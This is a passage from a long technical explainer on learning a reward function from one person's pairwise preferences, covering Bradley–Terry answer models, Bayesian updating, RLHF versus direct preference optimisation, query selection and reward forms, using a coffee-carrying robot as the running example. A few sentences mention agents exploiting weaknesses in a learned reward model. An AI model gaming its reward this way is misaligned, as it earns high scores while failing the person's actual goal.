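# Learning a Reward Function from a Few Questions to One Person, Then Optimising It with Reinforcement Learning

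## What is to be learned, from whom, and in what steps

Preference-based reward learning is a way to teach a robot or software agent a goal that nobody can program directly. A person compares examples of behaviour, and the agent uses the answers to infer a numerical measure of what that person likes. It then searches for behaviour that scores well on that measure. Researchers have worked on the method since at least 2011, first on small control problems and later on robot arms, simulated driving and video games. One person can answer only a limited number of questions, so much of the research concerns which questions to ask.

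### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. The *state* at each moment consists of the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup and laptop. An *action* is the robot's next move, such as a small turn of one joint. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete carry across the desk. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, so that behaviour the person likes better collects a higher total. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these terms with a video game, where the score supplies the reward. Carrying coffee has no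 score, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose the person cares about the distance between cup and laptop, the time the carry takes and the tilt of the cup. Each of these measured quantities is a *feature*, and the simplest reward function is a weighted sum of them:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × distance − w₂ × time − w₃ × tilt

The robot can measure the features itself, but the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unknown and differ between people. In an invented example with two routes and two owners, the careful owner's weights are 0.1 per centimetre, 0.5 per second and 0.2 per degree of tilt, while the hurried owner's are 0.05, 1 and 0.2.

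| | Wide route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 30 cm | 10 cm |
| Time taken | 6 s | 4 s |
| Tilt of the cup | 5° | 5° |
| Total reward, careful owner | −1 | −2 |
| Total reward, hurried owner | −5.5 | −4.5 |

The careful owner prefers the wide route by 1, and the hurried owner prefers the direct route by 1. Only these gaps matter, so adding 100 to every total would not change either preference.

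Real experiments use almost the same task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a seven-joint arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Four features matter: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. They added distractors, such as an apple and a fork, which should get a weight of zero. Their program sums each feature over every state along the way, whereas the example above measures each feature once over the whole carry. In an earlier experiment, from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot carried a cup under an objective with only three features: the length of the trajectory, the distance from the table and the orientation of the cup.

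### Why the person does not simply write the reward, or demonstrate it

With three features, the owner could in principle type in three numbers, but few people could say how many seconds of delay a centimetre of clearance is worth, and an optimiser will pursue whatever trade-off the numbers imply. For many tasks, even the list of features is unclear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Optimising a simple approximation of the reward often produces behaviour that scores highly but is not what the person wanted.

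A small grasping experiment shows how easily a plausible reward formula can leave out part of the task. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a robot hand learn to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. They first wrote a reward by hand, based on the total force at the fingertips. With this reward, the robot lifted the box reliably in two of three trials, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation, which was also part of the goal and is hard to express in terms of fingertip forces. A reward learned from an expert's ratings of the grasps, using the same force measurements, led to stable and correctly oriented grasps in all three trials. The researchers described their hand-written reward as naive, so a more patient engineer might have written one that worked as well as the learned reward.

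The other obvious route is demonstration, in which the owner guides the arm past the laptop by hand and the robot looks for a reward function under which that movement would be good. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It works well when the person can perform the task, but often they cannot. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, mention moving an arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Daniel and colleagues mention throwing a basketball, where the teacher might first have to become an expert at throwing with a robot's arm. Judging a movement is easier than performing it, and Zhang and colleagues compare the person to a sports coach, who can usually improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

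Even a competent demonstration can mislead. Bıyık (2021) describes a car that has learned from its owner's driving and then meets an aggressive driver unlike anyone in the demonstrations. The car imitates what it was shown and causes an accident. Merker and colleagues point to limited attention: someone guiding the arm may watch the laptop closely and forget about the person sitting next to it. The demonstration is then good evidence about how to weight the laptop but misleading evidence about how to weight the person.

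Comparisons avoid these problems but provide less information. A demonstration contains a whole movement, while the answer to "this one or that one?" carries at most one bit. For this reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone very inefficient and combine preferences with demonstrations. Comparisons also reduce physical demand more clearly than overall workload. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 others who had corrected a robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the first group reported far less physical demand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not statistically significant.

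### Propose, ask, update, optimise, repeat

The work proceeds in a loop. The robot first needs some behaviours to show. Merker and colleagues prepared 50,000 trajectories in advance by taking simple movements between 5,000 random pairs of start and end points and bending each in ten ways. Other systems generate new behaviours as they learn. The robot picks two behaviours, for instance the wide route and the direct route, shows them to the owner and asks which is better.

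To learn from the reply, the robot needs an *answer model*, which states how likely each answer would be if a given reward function were the true one. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours. If the totals are equal, the chance that the person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the reward to the Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The weights therefore represent both what the person prefers and how consistently they answer. Doubling all the weights keeps the routes in the same order but makes the predicted answers more consistent. Real people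 depart from the formula in known ways, but most of the research starts from it.

The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward functions that the owner may have. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance that an owner with that reward would give that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the robot knows that the owner is either the careful or the hurried person from the table and begins at 50% for each. The owner picks the wide route. That answer had a 73% chance under the careful weights and 27% under the hurried weights, so the belief in "careful" rises to 73%. A second answer of the same strength raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. In practice there are infinitely many possible weights, so the computer represents the belief by a large sample of weight vectors, but the arithmetic is the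 same.

The robot then optimises its behaviour against its current estimate of the reward, such as the average of the weights under the belief. To find the behaviour with the highest total reward, it may pick the best trajectory from a prepared bank, plan a new one or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

The loop then repeats, in whole or in part depending on the system. If the trajectories exist beforehand, the robot can ask all its questions, updating after each answer, and optimise once at the end. A robot that is still learning to move has to develop the reward and the policy together. Daniel and colleagues explain that an untrained robot produces only poor grasps, so a reward learned from its first attempts is based on no examples of good ones. Christiano and colleagues found that asking for new answers throughout training also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the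 learned reward.

### When there is only one person to ask

Much of this would also work with a crowd, but the reward function should represent one person's preferences. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) call the right behaviour "highly personal". One user wants a household robot to fetch the plates quickly, while another wants it to stay well clear of obstacles. Pooling their answers can erase this difference. Averaging the weights of the careful and the hurried owner above makes the two routes tie at −3.25, so the robot has no grounds for choosing either, although each owner leans towards one.

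Experiments rarely test this personal side directly. Merker and colleagues told their 12 participants what the robot should achieve and showed them three trajectories that scored well on the known reward, then asked ten questions per task. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a description of the task in one or two sentences. Researchers assign the goal because they need a correct answer to measure the result against, but this means they measure how well a person can pass on an assigned goal. Someone who is working out their own wishes while answering may well be less consistent.

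A mistake also matters more with only one respondent, because there are no answers from other people to outweigh it. If the careful owner presses the wrong button at the first question, the robot assigns a 73% probability to "hurried" and needs one correct answer of equal strength just to return to its starting point. Repeating the question can correct a slip of the finger, but it uses up a question and doesn't help if the owner misjudges the distance in the video the same way every time.

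The owner's patience is also limited, and losing it can lead to more mistakes. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) note that all the proposals are bad at the start of a session, so the user may have no preference among them. Near the end all of them are good, and the differences become too small to judge reliably. A user who gets little in return at either stage may become careless, which leads to worse proposals. They tested part of this with a simulated user on a grid of 25 cells. When the program underestimated the user's competence, it learned more slowly and showed less useful comparisons, and the simulated user then made *more* mistakes. The simulated user was a formula that errs more often when two options are close in value, so boredom played no part in the result. A real person's fatigue would add to the effect. Bıyık and colleagues respond to the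 same problem by assigning a penalty to every question, such as the time it takes to answer.

### Early work, and two lines of research

The loop was developed in swarm robotics, where engineers know what the group of robots should do but cannot say what reward each robot should receive. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had the robot demonstrate a behaviour, asked an expert to rank it against the best earlier one, and used the ranking to choose the next attempt. They tested this on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. Their *APRIL* (2012) added a rule for picking the behaviour whose ranking would be most useful. It was tested on two standard simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting the doses in a cancer treatment. After about 15 rankings, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had been given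 an expert trajectory at the start. The rankings in both problems came from a program that made no errors of judgement.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had their expert compare two short runs from the same starting state, which is easier than comparing two complete performances. But they inferred the policy the expert had in mind rather than a reward, and their expert was again a program. Two years later, Daniel and colleagues used a human expert with a physical robot. The expert gave numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and the three trials took 6, 12 and 27 ratings. During the third trial, a joint in the robot's thumb failed, and the robot needed extra ratings to learn a different grip. In the same year, *Programming by Feedback* reported that a small humanoid robot learned to reach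 a target posture in 10 interactions when the task had 13 states and in 24 when it had 20.

The research divided in 2017 with two papers. In one, Sadigh and colleagues worked on simulated driving. For each question, their program composed new pairs of trajectories and chose the pair expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. They then tested it with real people. In robotics, this paper began what could be called the small-feature line, which includes later work by Bıyık and by Merker. In this line, a researcher fixes a short list of features, the computer maintains a full probability distribution over their weights, and about 5 to 30 answers are enough to be useful.

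Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the reward from the agent's observations and actions, without a list of features. They tested this on simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and on Atari games. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and each comparison typically took them three to five seconds. The agents learned most of the tasks from several hundred to several thousand comparisons, which took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. They also learned a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function, from about an hour of feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but less than ten times the human effort, because the clips were so short. They used an *ensemble*, several networks trained on overlapping samples of the same answers, and took disagreement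 among the networks as a sign of uncertainty, instead of computing a full belief. Later work using this neural-network approach needs between fifty and several thousand answers.

Methods that use a small set of features need few answers because the researcher has already supplied most of the knowledge by choosing the features. If the careful owner also dislikes the cup passing over a stack of papers, and no feature measures that, the robot cannot learn it from any number of answers. Its belief will settle on the weights that explain the owner's choices least badly. A neural network that receives an image of the whole desk could in principle learn about the papers, but it would also have to learn from the same answers that the colour of the cup does not matter.

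## Whether to learn a reward or a policy

Most of the methods described so far turn a person's answers into a reward function and then search for behaviour that scores well on it. A robot can also learn a policy directly from the answers, without a reward function. This avoids reinforcement learning, which is often slow and unstable, but it ties what the robot learns more closely to the situations the person has judged.

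### The same answer, learned in two ways

Suppose an owner's reward for carrying a cup is 10 times the distance from the laptop in metres, minus the time taken in seconds. Route A stays 1 m from the laptop and takes 12 seconds. Route B passes within 0.2 m and takes 8 seconds. The owner watches both and picks A. One robot uses this answer to learn the reward, while another adopts the policy of taking route A. Someone then moves the laptop so that both routes pass 1.5 m from it.

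| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in its first position | 10 × 1 − 12 = −2 | 10 × 0.2 − 8 = −6 |
| Laptop moved | 10 × 1.5 − 12 = 3 | 10 × 1.5 − 8 = 7 |

The robot with the reward recalculates the totals and switches to B without asking anything, while the robot with the copied policy keeps using A and takes four seconds longer than necessary on every trip.

The example favours the reward, because the robot could not learn the number 10 from one answer. Choosing A shows only that 0.8 m of extra clearance is worth more to the owner than 4 seconds, so a metre is worth more than 5 seconds. After the move the distances are equal, and any reward that counts time against a route will favour B. But the owner chose the slower route, which gives no evidence that the owner dislikes delay. The robot must assume this dislike from the start or ask another question.

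The example also understates what a policy can do. A policy that takes the laptop's position as an input could learn to switch routes if the owner had answered questions with the laptop in several places. The reward, however, needs only new measurements of distance and time.

### Fitting a policy to the answers

Wilson and colleagues assumed that their expert prefers whichever of two runs is closer to what a target policy would have done. Each answer updates a belief over policies rather than rewards. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues instead used preference-based policy iteration. Their agent tries each available action in a state, follows its current policy from there, and uses comparisons of the outcomes to learn a ranking of the actions. The top-ranked actions become the next policy, and the process repeats. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*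 (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as learning a preference model rather than a reward.

The best-known direct method today is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They designed it for language models, where the behaviour is a written response y to a prompt x. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO removes the separate reward model in five steps.

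1. Start with the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to find the policy π that maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here r is the reward, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving.

2. Write down the exact solution, which mathematicians already knew:

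   π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Finding Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation in practice.

3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

4. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

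   P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

   Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability.

5. Replace π\* with a trainable policy and adjust it until the formula gives a high probability to the answers that people actually gave. This is ordinary classification, with no reinforcement learning.

The best policy's probabilities contain the difference between the rewards. Suppose the reference policy takes A and B equally often, and β is 2. If the rewards for A and B are −2 and −6, the best policy takes A 88% of the time and B 12%. From these probabilities, 2 × log(0.88/0.12) gives about 4, the difference between the two rewards. This is why Rafailov and colleagues describe the language model as secretly a reward model.

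The derivation needs several assumptions. The person must answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The reference policy must be worth staying close to, and it must give some probability to every behaviour that could turn out to be good. The two behaviours must start from the same situation, or Z(x) will not cancel. The trainable policy must be flexible enough to represent the best policy. The derivation also assumes that the policy fully controls its output. This is true of a language model, since each new word is added to the text, but a robot's trajectory also depends on physics and sometimes on chance, so the solution in step 2 does not carry over directly to whole trajectories.

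Very small sets of answers cause another problem. If the owner has answered only once, the DPO fit keeps improving as the probability of B falls towards zero, whatever the value of β, so it does not stop at 88%. A reward network fitted in the same way has this problem too, because widening the gap between the two rewards always improves the fit. A belief that starts from a sensible prior avoids it, because one answer can shift the belief only by a limited amount.

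Two related methods deal with sequences of actions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaces total reward with the *advantage*, which measures how an action compares with what the best policy would achieve from the same state. If the best policy also keeps some randomness in its choices, an action's advantage is proportional to the log of the probability the policy gives it. A segment's score is then a sum of log-probabilities, so the policy can learn directly from comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) applies this to control from recorded data, with a vision-language model answering the queries instead of a person.

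*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trains a *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward after taking an action in a state, and calculates the reward that this estimate implies. On robotics benchmarks, it was competitive with methods that used two to ten times as many parameters. But the implied reward changes as the Q-function learns, which sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

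### Approval as the training signal

Instead of comparing finished movements, the person can watch the robot and react as it acts. The simplest reading of such reactions treats each one as a label for the action. Zhang and colleagues describe Advise, a method that assumes the person labels actions correctly with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is right is

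C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With a person who is correct 80% of the time, a lead of two labels gives 94%.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that the trainer mentally scores each action in each state as −1, 0 or +1. The agent learns to predict this score and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does no planning with the score, even though the score looks like a reward. Instead, it relies on the trainer to have already considered the consequences of each action. For example, a trainer who approves of the first step of a detour must have the whole detour in mind. Deep TAMER, a 2018 version that uses a neural network, outperformed its human trainers at the task.

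COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on the observation that people's reactions depend on how well the agent is already doing. An owner might praise the robot the first time it carries something carefully past the laptop and say nothing the fiftieth time. If the robot treats praise as a fixed reward, careful carrying will then appear to have lost its value. COACH instead treats the reaction as an advantage, a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour, and uses it to adjust the policy. In tests with artificial feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues found that settling on a good policy depends critically on whether the feedback has the meaning the algorithm assumes. Zhang and colleagues add that this meaning can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives.

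For a single owner, the main constraint is attention. Approval requires someone to be there while the robot learns. Feedback that refers to the robot's current habits is also hard to reuse once those habits change, whereas the answer "A is better than B" remains valid until the owner's taste changes.

### Searching by ranking

If the owner wants just one good behaviour, such as a particular way of handing over a cup, the robot can search for it using only rankings, without any reward values. A common method is the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES). Each behaviour is a point in a space of a few numbers, which might be measured features or a neural network's summary of the movement. The program draws several candidates from a bell-shaped cloud in this space, and the owner ranks them. The program then moves the centre of the cloud towards the highest-ranked candidates,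 stretches the cloud in directions that have led to improvement, and draws new candidates.

Candidates from the same cloud often look alike, which makes people more likely to rank them wrongly. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) changes how the program picks its candidates. Its version, CMA-ES-IG, draws many points, sorts them into as many clusters as there are behaviours to show, and presents the centre of each cluster. "IG" stands for information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward after an answer. Clearly different options increase this gain because people answer more reliably.

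They compared CMA-ES-IG with ordinary CMA-ES and with a method that maximises information gain alone. In simulation, 100 artificial users ranked four behaviours at a time for 30 rounds. With four features, pure information gain estimated the users' weights most accurately. Its average alignment with the true weights was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 against 0.37 for pure information gain. It also took 5 milliseconds to choose a query at that size, while pure information gain took about 6 seconds.

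CMA-ES-IG also showed users better behaviours at every number of features. Pure information gain selects behaviours that its current estimate rates equally, so that the user's answer will distinguish between them. As the estimate becomes accurate, such behaviours become mediocre by the user's standards, so the user sees no sign that the robot is learning.

Fourteen people then taught two real robots by ranking three behaviours at a time. One robot was an arm that handed over a marker, cup or spoon, and the other was Blossom, a small tabletop robot that made happy, sad or angry gestures.

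| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall ranking by users (0–2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

All of CMA-ES-IG's leads were statistically significant except its lead over information gain in ease of use. But the researchers could not know what each person really wanted, so the study measured how people felt about the teaching, but not whether they ended up with the right behaviour. The participants were university students, and the behaviours came from prepared sets of 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures.

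The comparison also gives little evidence about whether to learn a reward, because in the simulations all three methods used the rankings to update the same kind of belief over reward weights. The methods differed in how they chose which behaviours to show. Dennler and colleagues in effect combined the two approaches. The search supplies examples that visibly improve, and the belief lets the robot predict which behaviour the user would like best. Search without such a belief ends with one behaviour, so if the laptop moves, the user has to start ranking again.

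### The best case for each side

A reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it leads to. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the example of a maze. An agent learning the reward only needs to see that people prefer paths that reach the goal without going through walls, but an agent learning the best policy directly needs answers that determine which way to turn in every cell.

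Once the robot has the reward, it can practise without asking the person anything more. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for simulated robot tasks from just ten comparisons each. They fitted reward models to the answers, used the models to label a large set of recorded movements, and trained a policy on the labelled recordings. On a sweeping task the agent scored 78.5, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. An agent trained the same way but with every reward set to zero scored 29.0. On a pushing task, however, the two scores were 59.1 and 57.5, so the ten answers added almost nothing to what the agent could learn from the recordings alone.

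Learning a reward also makes it easier to choose the next question. The owner's choice of route A shows that a metre of clearance is worth more than 5 seconds, but it could be worth 6 seconds or 20. Asking about a route that gains a metre but takes 12 seconds longer would distinguish between these cases. A robot can also choose questions using a belief over policies, as Wilson and colleagues did, but a belief over three feature weights is far easier to maintain than one over policies that cover every position of the arm.

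*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that the reinforcement learning algorithm of Christiano and colleagues' era needs fresh attempts from the current policy, so it suits simulated robots and language models, which can make new attempts easily. For a real arm, where attempts are harder to collect, the paper proposes algorithms that can reuse earlier ones.

Learning a policy directly avoids the two-stage procedure of learning a reward and then optimising it. Rafailov and colleagues describe that procedure as complex and often unstable for language models, because it involves training several models and generating new responses throughout training. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement learning method and matched or beat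 it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Direct learning also has no separate reward model, so the policy can't learn to exploit behaviour that such a model wrongly scores highly.

Information theory also gives a reason to learn a policy directly. All of the robot's information about the owner's taste comes from the answers. Fitting a reward model can lose some of that information, and practising against the model cannot add any. For instance, a reward with no feature for the stack of papers cannot represent the owner's wish to avoid it, but a policy trained on camera images could still learn to avoid the stack.

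In practice, direct methods often do better when they use a learned preference model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with an iterative version that first fits a preference model to the recorded answers. In each round, the current policy generates several responses, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The iterative version consistently beat ordinary DPO, but it reintroduces a learned model whose mistakes the policy can exploit.

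### When each approach wins

Swamy and colleagues proved that learning a reward first and learning a policy directly lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best fit in each. In their experiments, which came close to these conditions, learning a reward first still worked better.

The task was to summarise posts. Both methods used the same starting model, the same comparisons and the same optimiser, DPO. The direct method trained on the comparisons alone. For the two-stage method, the researchers fitted a reward model to those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every amount of data they tried.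 The two-stage method could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO training, without any new human answers.

Of the several explanations Swamy and colleagues considered, they favour the one in the maze example. They argue that the reward is easier to learn because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that learning it narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as larger ones. More practice alone did not seem to be the reason, because nearly tripling the generated data barely helped.

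If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing a summary is no harder than judging one. For two-word summaries, where writing is hardly harder, the two-stage method gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the score was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, because judging then requires knowing the text that the model should write. Both results support the explanation, but they come from the same summarisation task.

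Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, asked what happens when the models are too limited to represent the truth. With unlimited answers and perfect training, they proved the following:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best behaviour** | Both are equally good | Direct learning is at least as good |
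| **Policy is too limited** | Two-stage learning is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, the two-stage method still finds the right reward and then the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose probabilities best match the answers, which may not be the best one. DPO can still do worse than the two-stage method after collecting new answers about the policy's latest behaviour. But when the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, such answers can make DPO better than both ordinary DPO and the two-stage method.

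Their result on limited data matters more for this subject. They constructed a case in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features and people have given n answers. The error of the learned reward shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while the error of the reward implied by DPO shrinks no faster than d/n. Ignoring constant factors, 3 relevant features out of 100 give about 14/n for the learned reward and 100/n for DPO. The gap arises because a policy must also account for what happens after each choice, which mixes many irrelevant features into the quantity it has to learn. With 4 relevant features out of 10, the same formulas give about 9/n and 10/n, so a robot with a short, well-chosen list of features would gain little from this effect.

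Learning a reward is the same as learning a policy when the policy chooses a whole response at once, with probabilities based on a weighted sum of features. The best policy and the reward then have the same weights. Much the same is true of a robot that picks complete trajectories from a prepared bank. We can call its weights a reward or a policy, and learning them requires the same answers either way. The distinction becomes important when the robot must make a series of decisions.

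The experiments by Shi and colleagues agreed with the theory. They used a language model with 774 million parameters and a known reward model standing in for the person. Two-stage learning did better when they restricted the policy, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separately trained reward model had the advantage as the number of comparisons fell. This test measured how well each model learned the preferences, while Swamy and colleagues measured the quality of the finished summaries. That difference may be why only Shi and colleagues found that the amount of data mattered.

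*DDO-RM* (2026) favours learning a reward first, partly because a reward model can be reused to score new candidates, but it warns that the results of Shi and colleagues depend on deliberately simplified models. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that the better choice depends on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how wrong the assumptions are.

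Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove a result closer to robotics in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. In each round, their algorithm receives one answer comparing two complete runs. It estimates the reward from these answers and separately learns from the runs how actions change the state. This separation is useful when one person is answering, because the robot can learn how its arm moves without using up any questions. They prove that the algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero as the rounds continue, and that the computation stays manageable. Many earlier algorithms with such guarantees had to search through all possible policies, which is infeasible. But the guarantee concerns the long run and gives no assurance about performance over the first 20 answers.

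None of these studies compares the two approaches using only the 5 to 30 answers that one owner might give. The language-model experiments use a thousand or more. Yang and colleagues used ten, but they compared their method only with other two-stage methods and did not test contrastive or inverse preference learning, which they name as alternatives. The argument for learning a reward at this scale therefore depends on the reward being simple and on the need to act in new surroundings. It is strong for a cup-carrying robot on a desk where things move. It is weaker for a greeting gesture that never changes, where ranking a few candidates may be enough, or for a language model that already has a good reference policy and thousands of recorded answers.

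## Choosing the form of the reward and the starting belief

Before asking its first question, a robot needs a form for the reward, which fixes the set of reward functions it can consider, and a starting belief over that set. These two choices largely determine how many answers the person will have to give.

Suppose the robot must place each unknown number in the reward in the correct tenth of its range. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per number. Each answer provides at most one bit, so the robot needs roughly 3.3 answers per number on average, at least.

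| Form of the reward | Unknown numbers | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three weighted features | 3 | 10 |
| Eight weighted features | 8 | 27 |
| Neural network restricted to 200 dimensions | 200 | 665 |
| Small neural network, 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units | about 5,600 | about 18,500 |

In practice, the robot needs less information from the person than these counts suggest. Many settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same reward, so the robot doesn't need every number, and a good starting belief supplies some of the bits before the person answers any questions.

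### Weighted features

The weighted sum from the coffee example is still the standard choice when only a few questions can be asked. A researcher picks the features Φ, and the robot learns the weights w in R = w · Φ. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, so that a run of consistent answers cannot increase the weights indefinitely. The limit also means that a very large weight on one feature leaves less room for the others.

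The robot usually samples weight vectors from its belief with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts from any weight vector and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It scores the old and new vectors by multiplying each one's starting probability by the probability of all the answers so far if that vector were correct. If the new vector scores higher, the algorithm moves there; otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. After thousands of steps, the share of steps spent in each region matches that region's probability. Each step takes only a few multiplications, so the robot can resample after every answer.

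The weakness of this form is that the reward can only change in a straight line with each feature. Suppose the owner likes the cup to pass 30 cm from the laptop, dislikes 10 cm because of spills, and dislikes 60 cm because the cup then hangs over the edge of the desk. A single weight on distance cannot express this, because preferring 30 cm to 10 cm implies a positive weight, which makes 60 cm the best of the three. A researcher could add the feature "difference from 30 cm", since the sum has to be linear only in the weights, but would need to know the preferred distance beforehand.

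### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* can learn such a peak from the answers. It has no weights. The robot instead holds a belief about the reward of every behaviour directly, and assumes that similar behaviours have similar rewards. A formula called the kernel sets how similar. A common one gives two behaviours at distance d the correlation

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length that the researcher chooses. With ℓ = 10 cm, the rewards for passing at 30 cm and 35 cm have a correlation of 0.88, while those for 30 cm and 60 cm have a correlation of 0.01. An answer about 30 cm therefore changes the belief about 35 cm and leaves 60 cm almost untouched, so the reward can rise and fall again.

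The drawback is that each answer gives the robot information only about feature values close to those in the question. If a feature has a range of 60 cm and each answer covers about 10 cm, the range contains six stretches. Three such features give 6³ = 216 regions, and eight give about 1.7 million. A robot does not have to visit every region to find a good one, but this growth explains why Gaussian processes work better with a few features than with many. The calculation is also harder, because the belief is no longer Gaussian after a Bradley–Terry answer. Programs often use a *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable rewards and fits a Gaussian around them.

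### Neural ensembles

Learning a reward without a feature list can take a very large number of answers. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of PEBBLE, a 2021 method that trains an ensemble of reward networks alongside the policy. It needed 25,000 comparisons, all answered by a program, to learn to open a drawer with a simulated arm.

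An ensemble is also a crude way to represent a belief. Five networks amount to five samples from a distribution over thousands of parameters. More networks would describe it better, but each has to retrain on all the answers whenever the person gives a new one. *Dropout* takes less computation because it trains only one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units, so that each random pattern acts as a different network. Researchers disagree about how well the spread of these networks' predictions reflects real uncertainty.

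### A neural reward with its uncertainty in 200 dimensions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps the network but tracks uncertainty in only a small part of its parameter space. Its method, PreferenceEKF, uses the *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. PreferenceEKF uses the filter to estimate the reward parameters, treating each answer as a measurement.

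1. The person answers 8 warm-up questions. The program trains a reward network on them for 420 steps, discards the first 20 versions of the network and keeps every second version after that, which leaves 200 snapshots.

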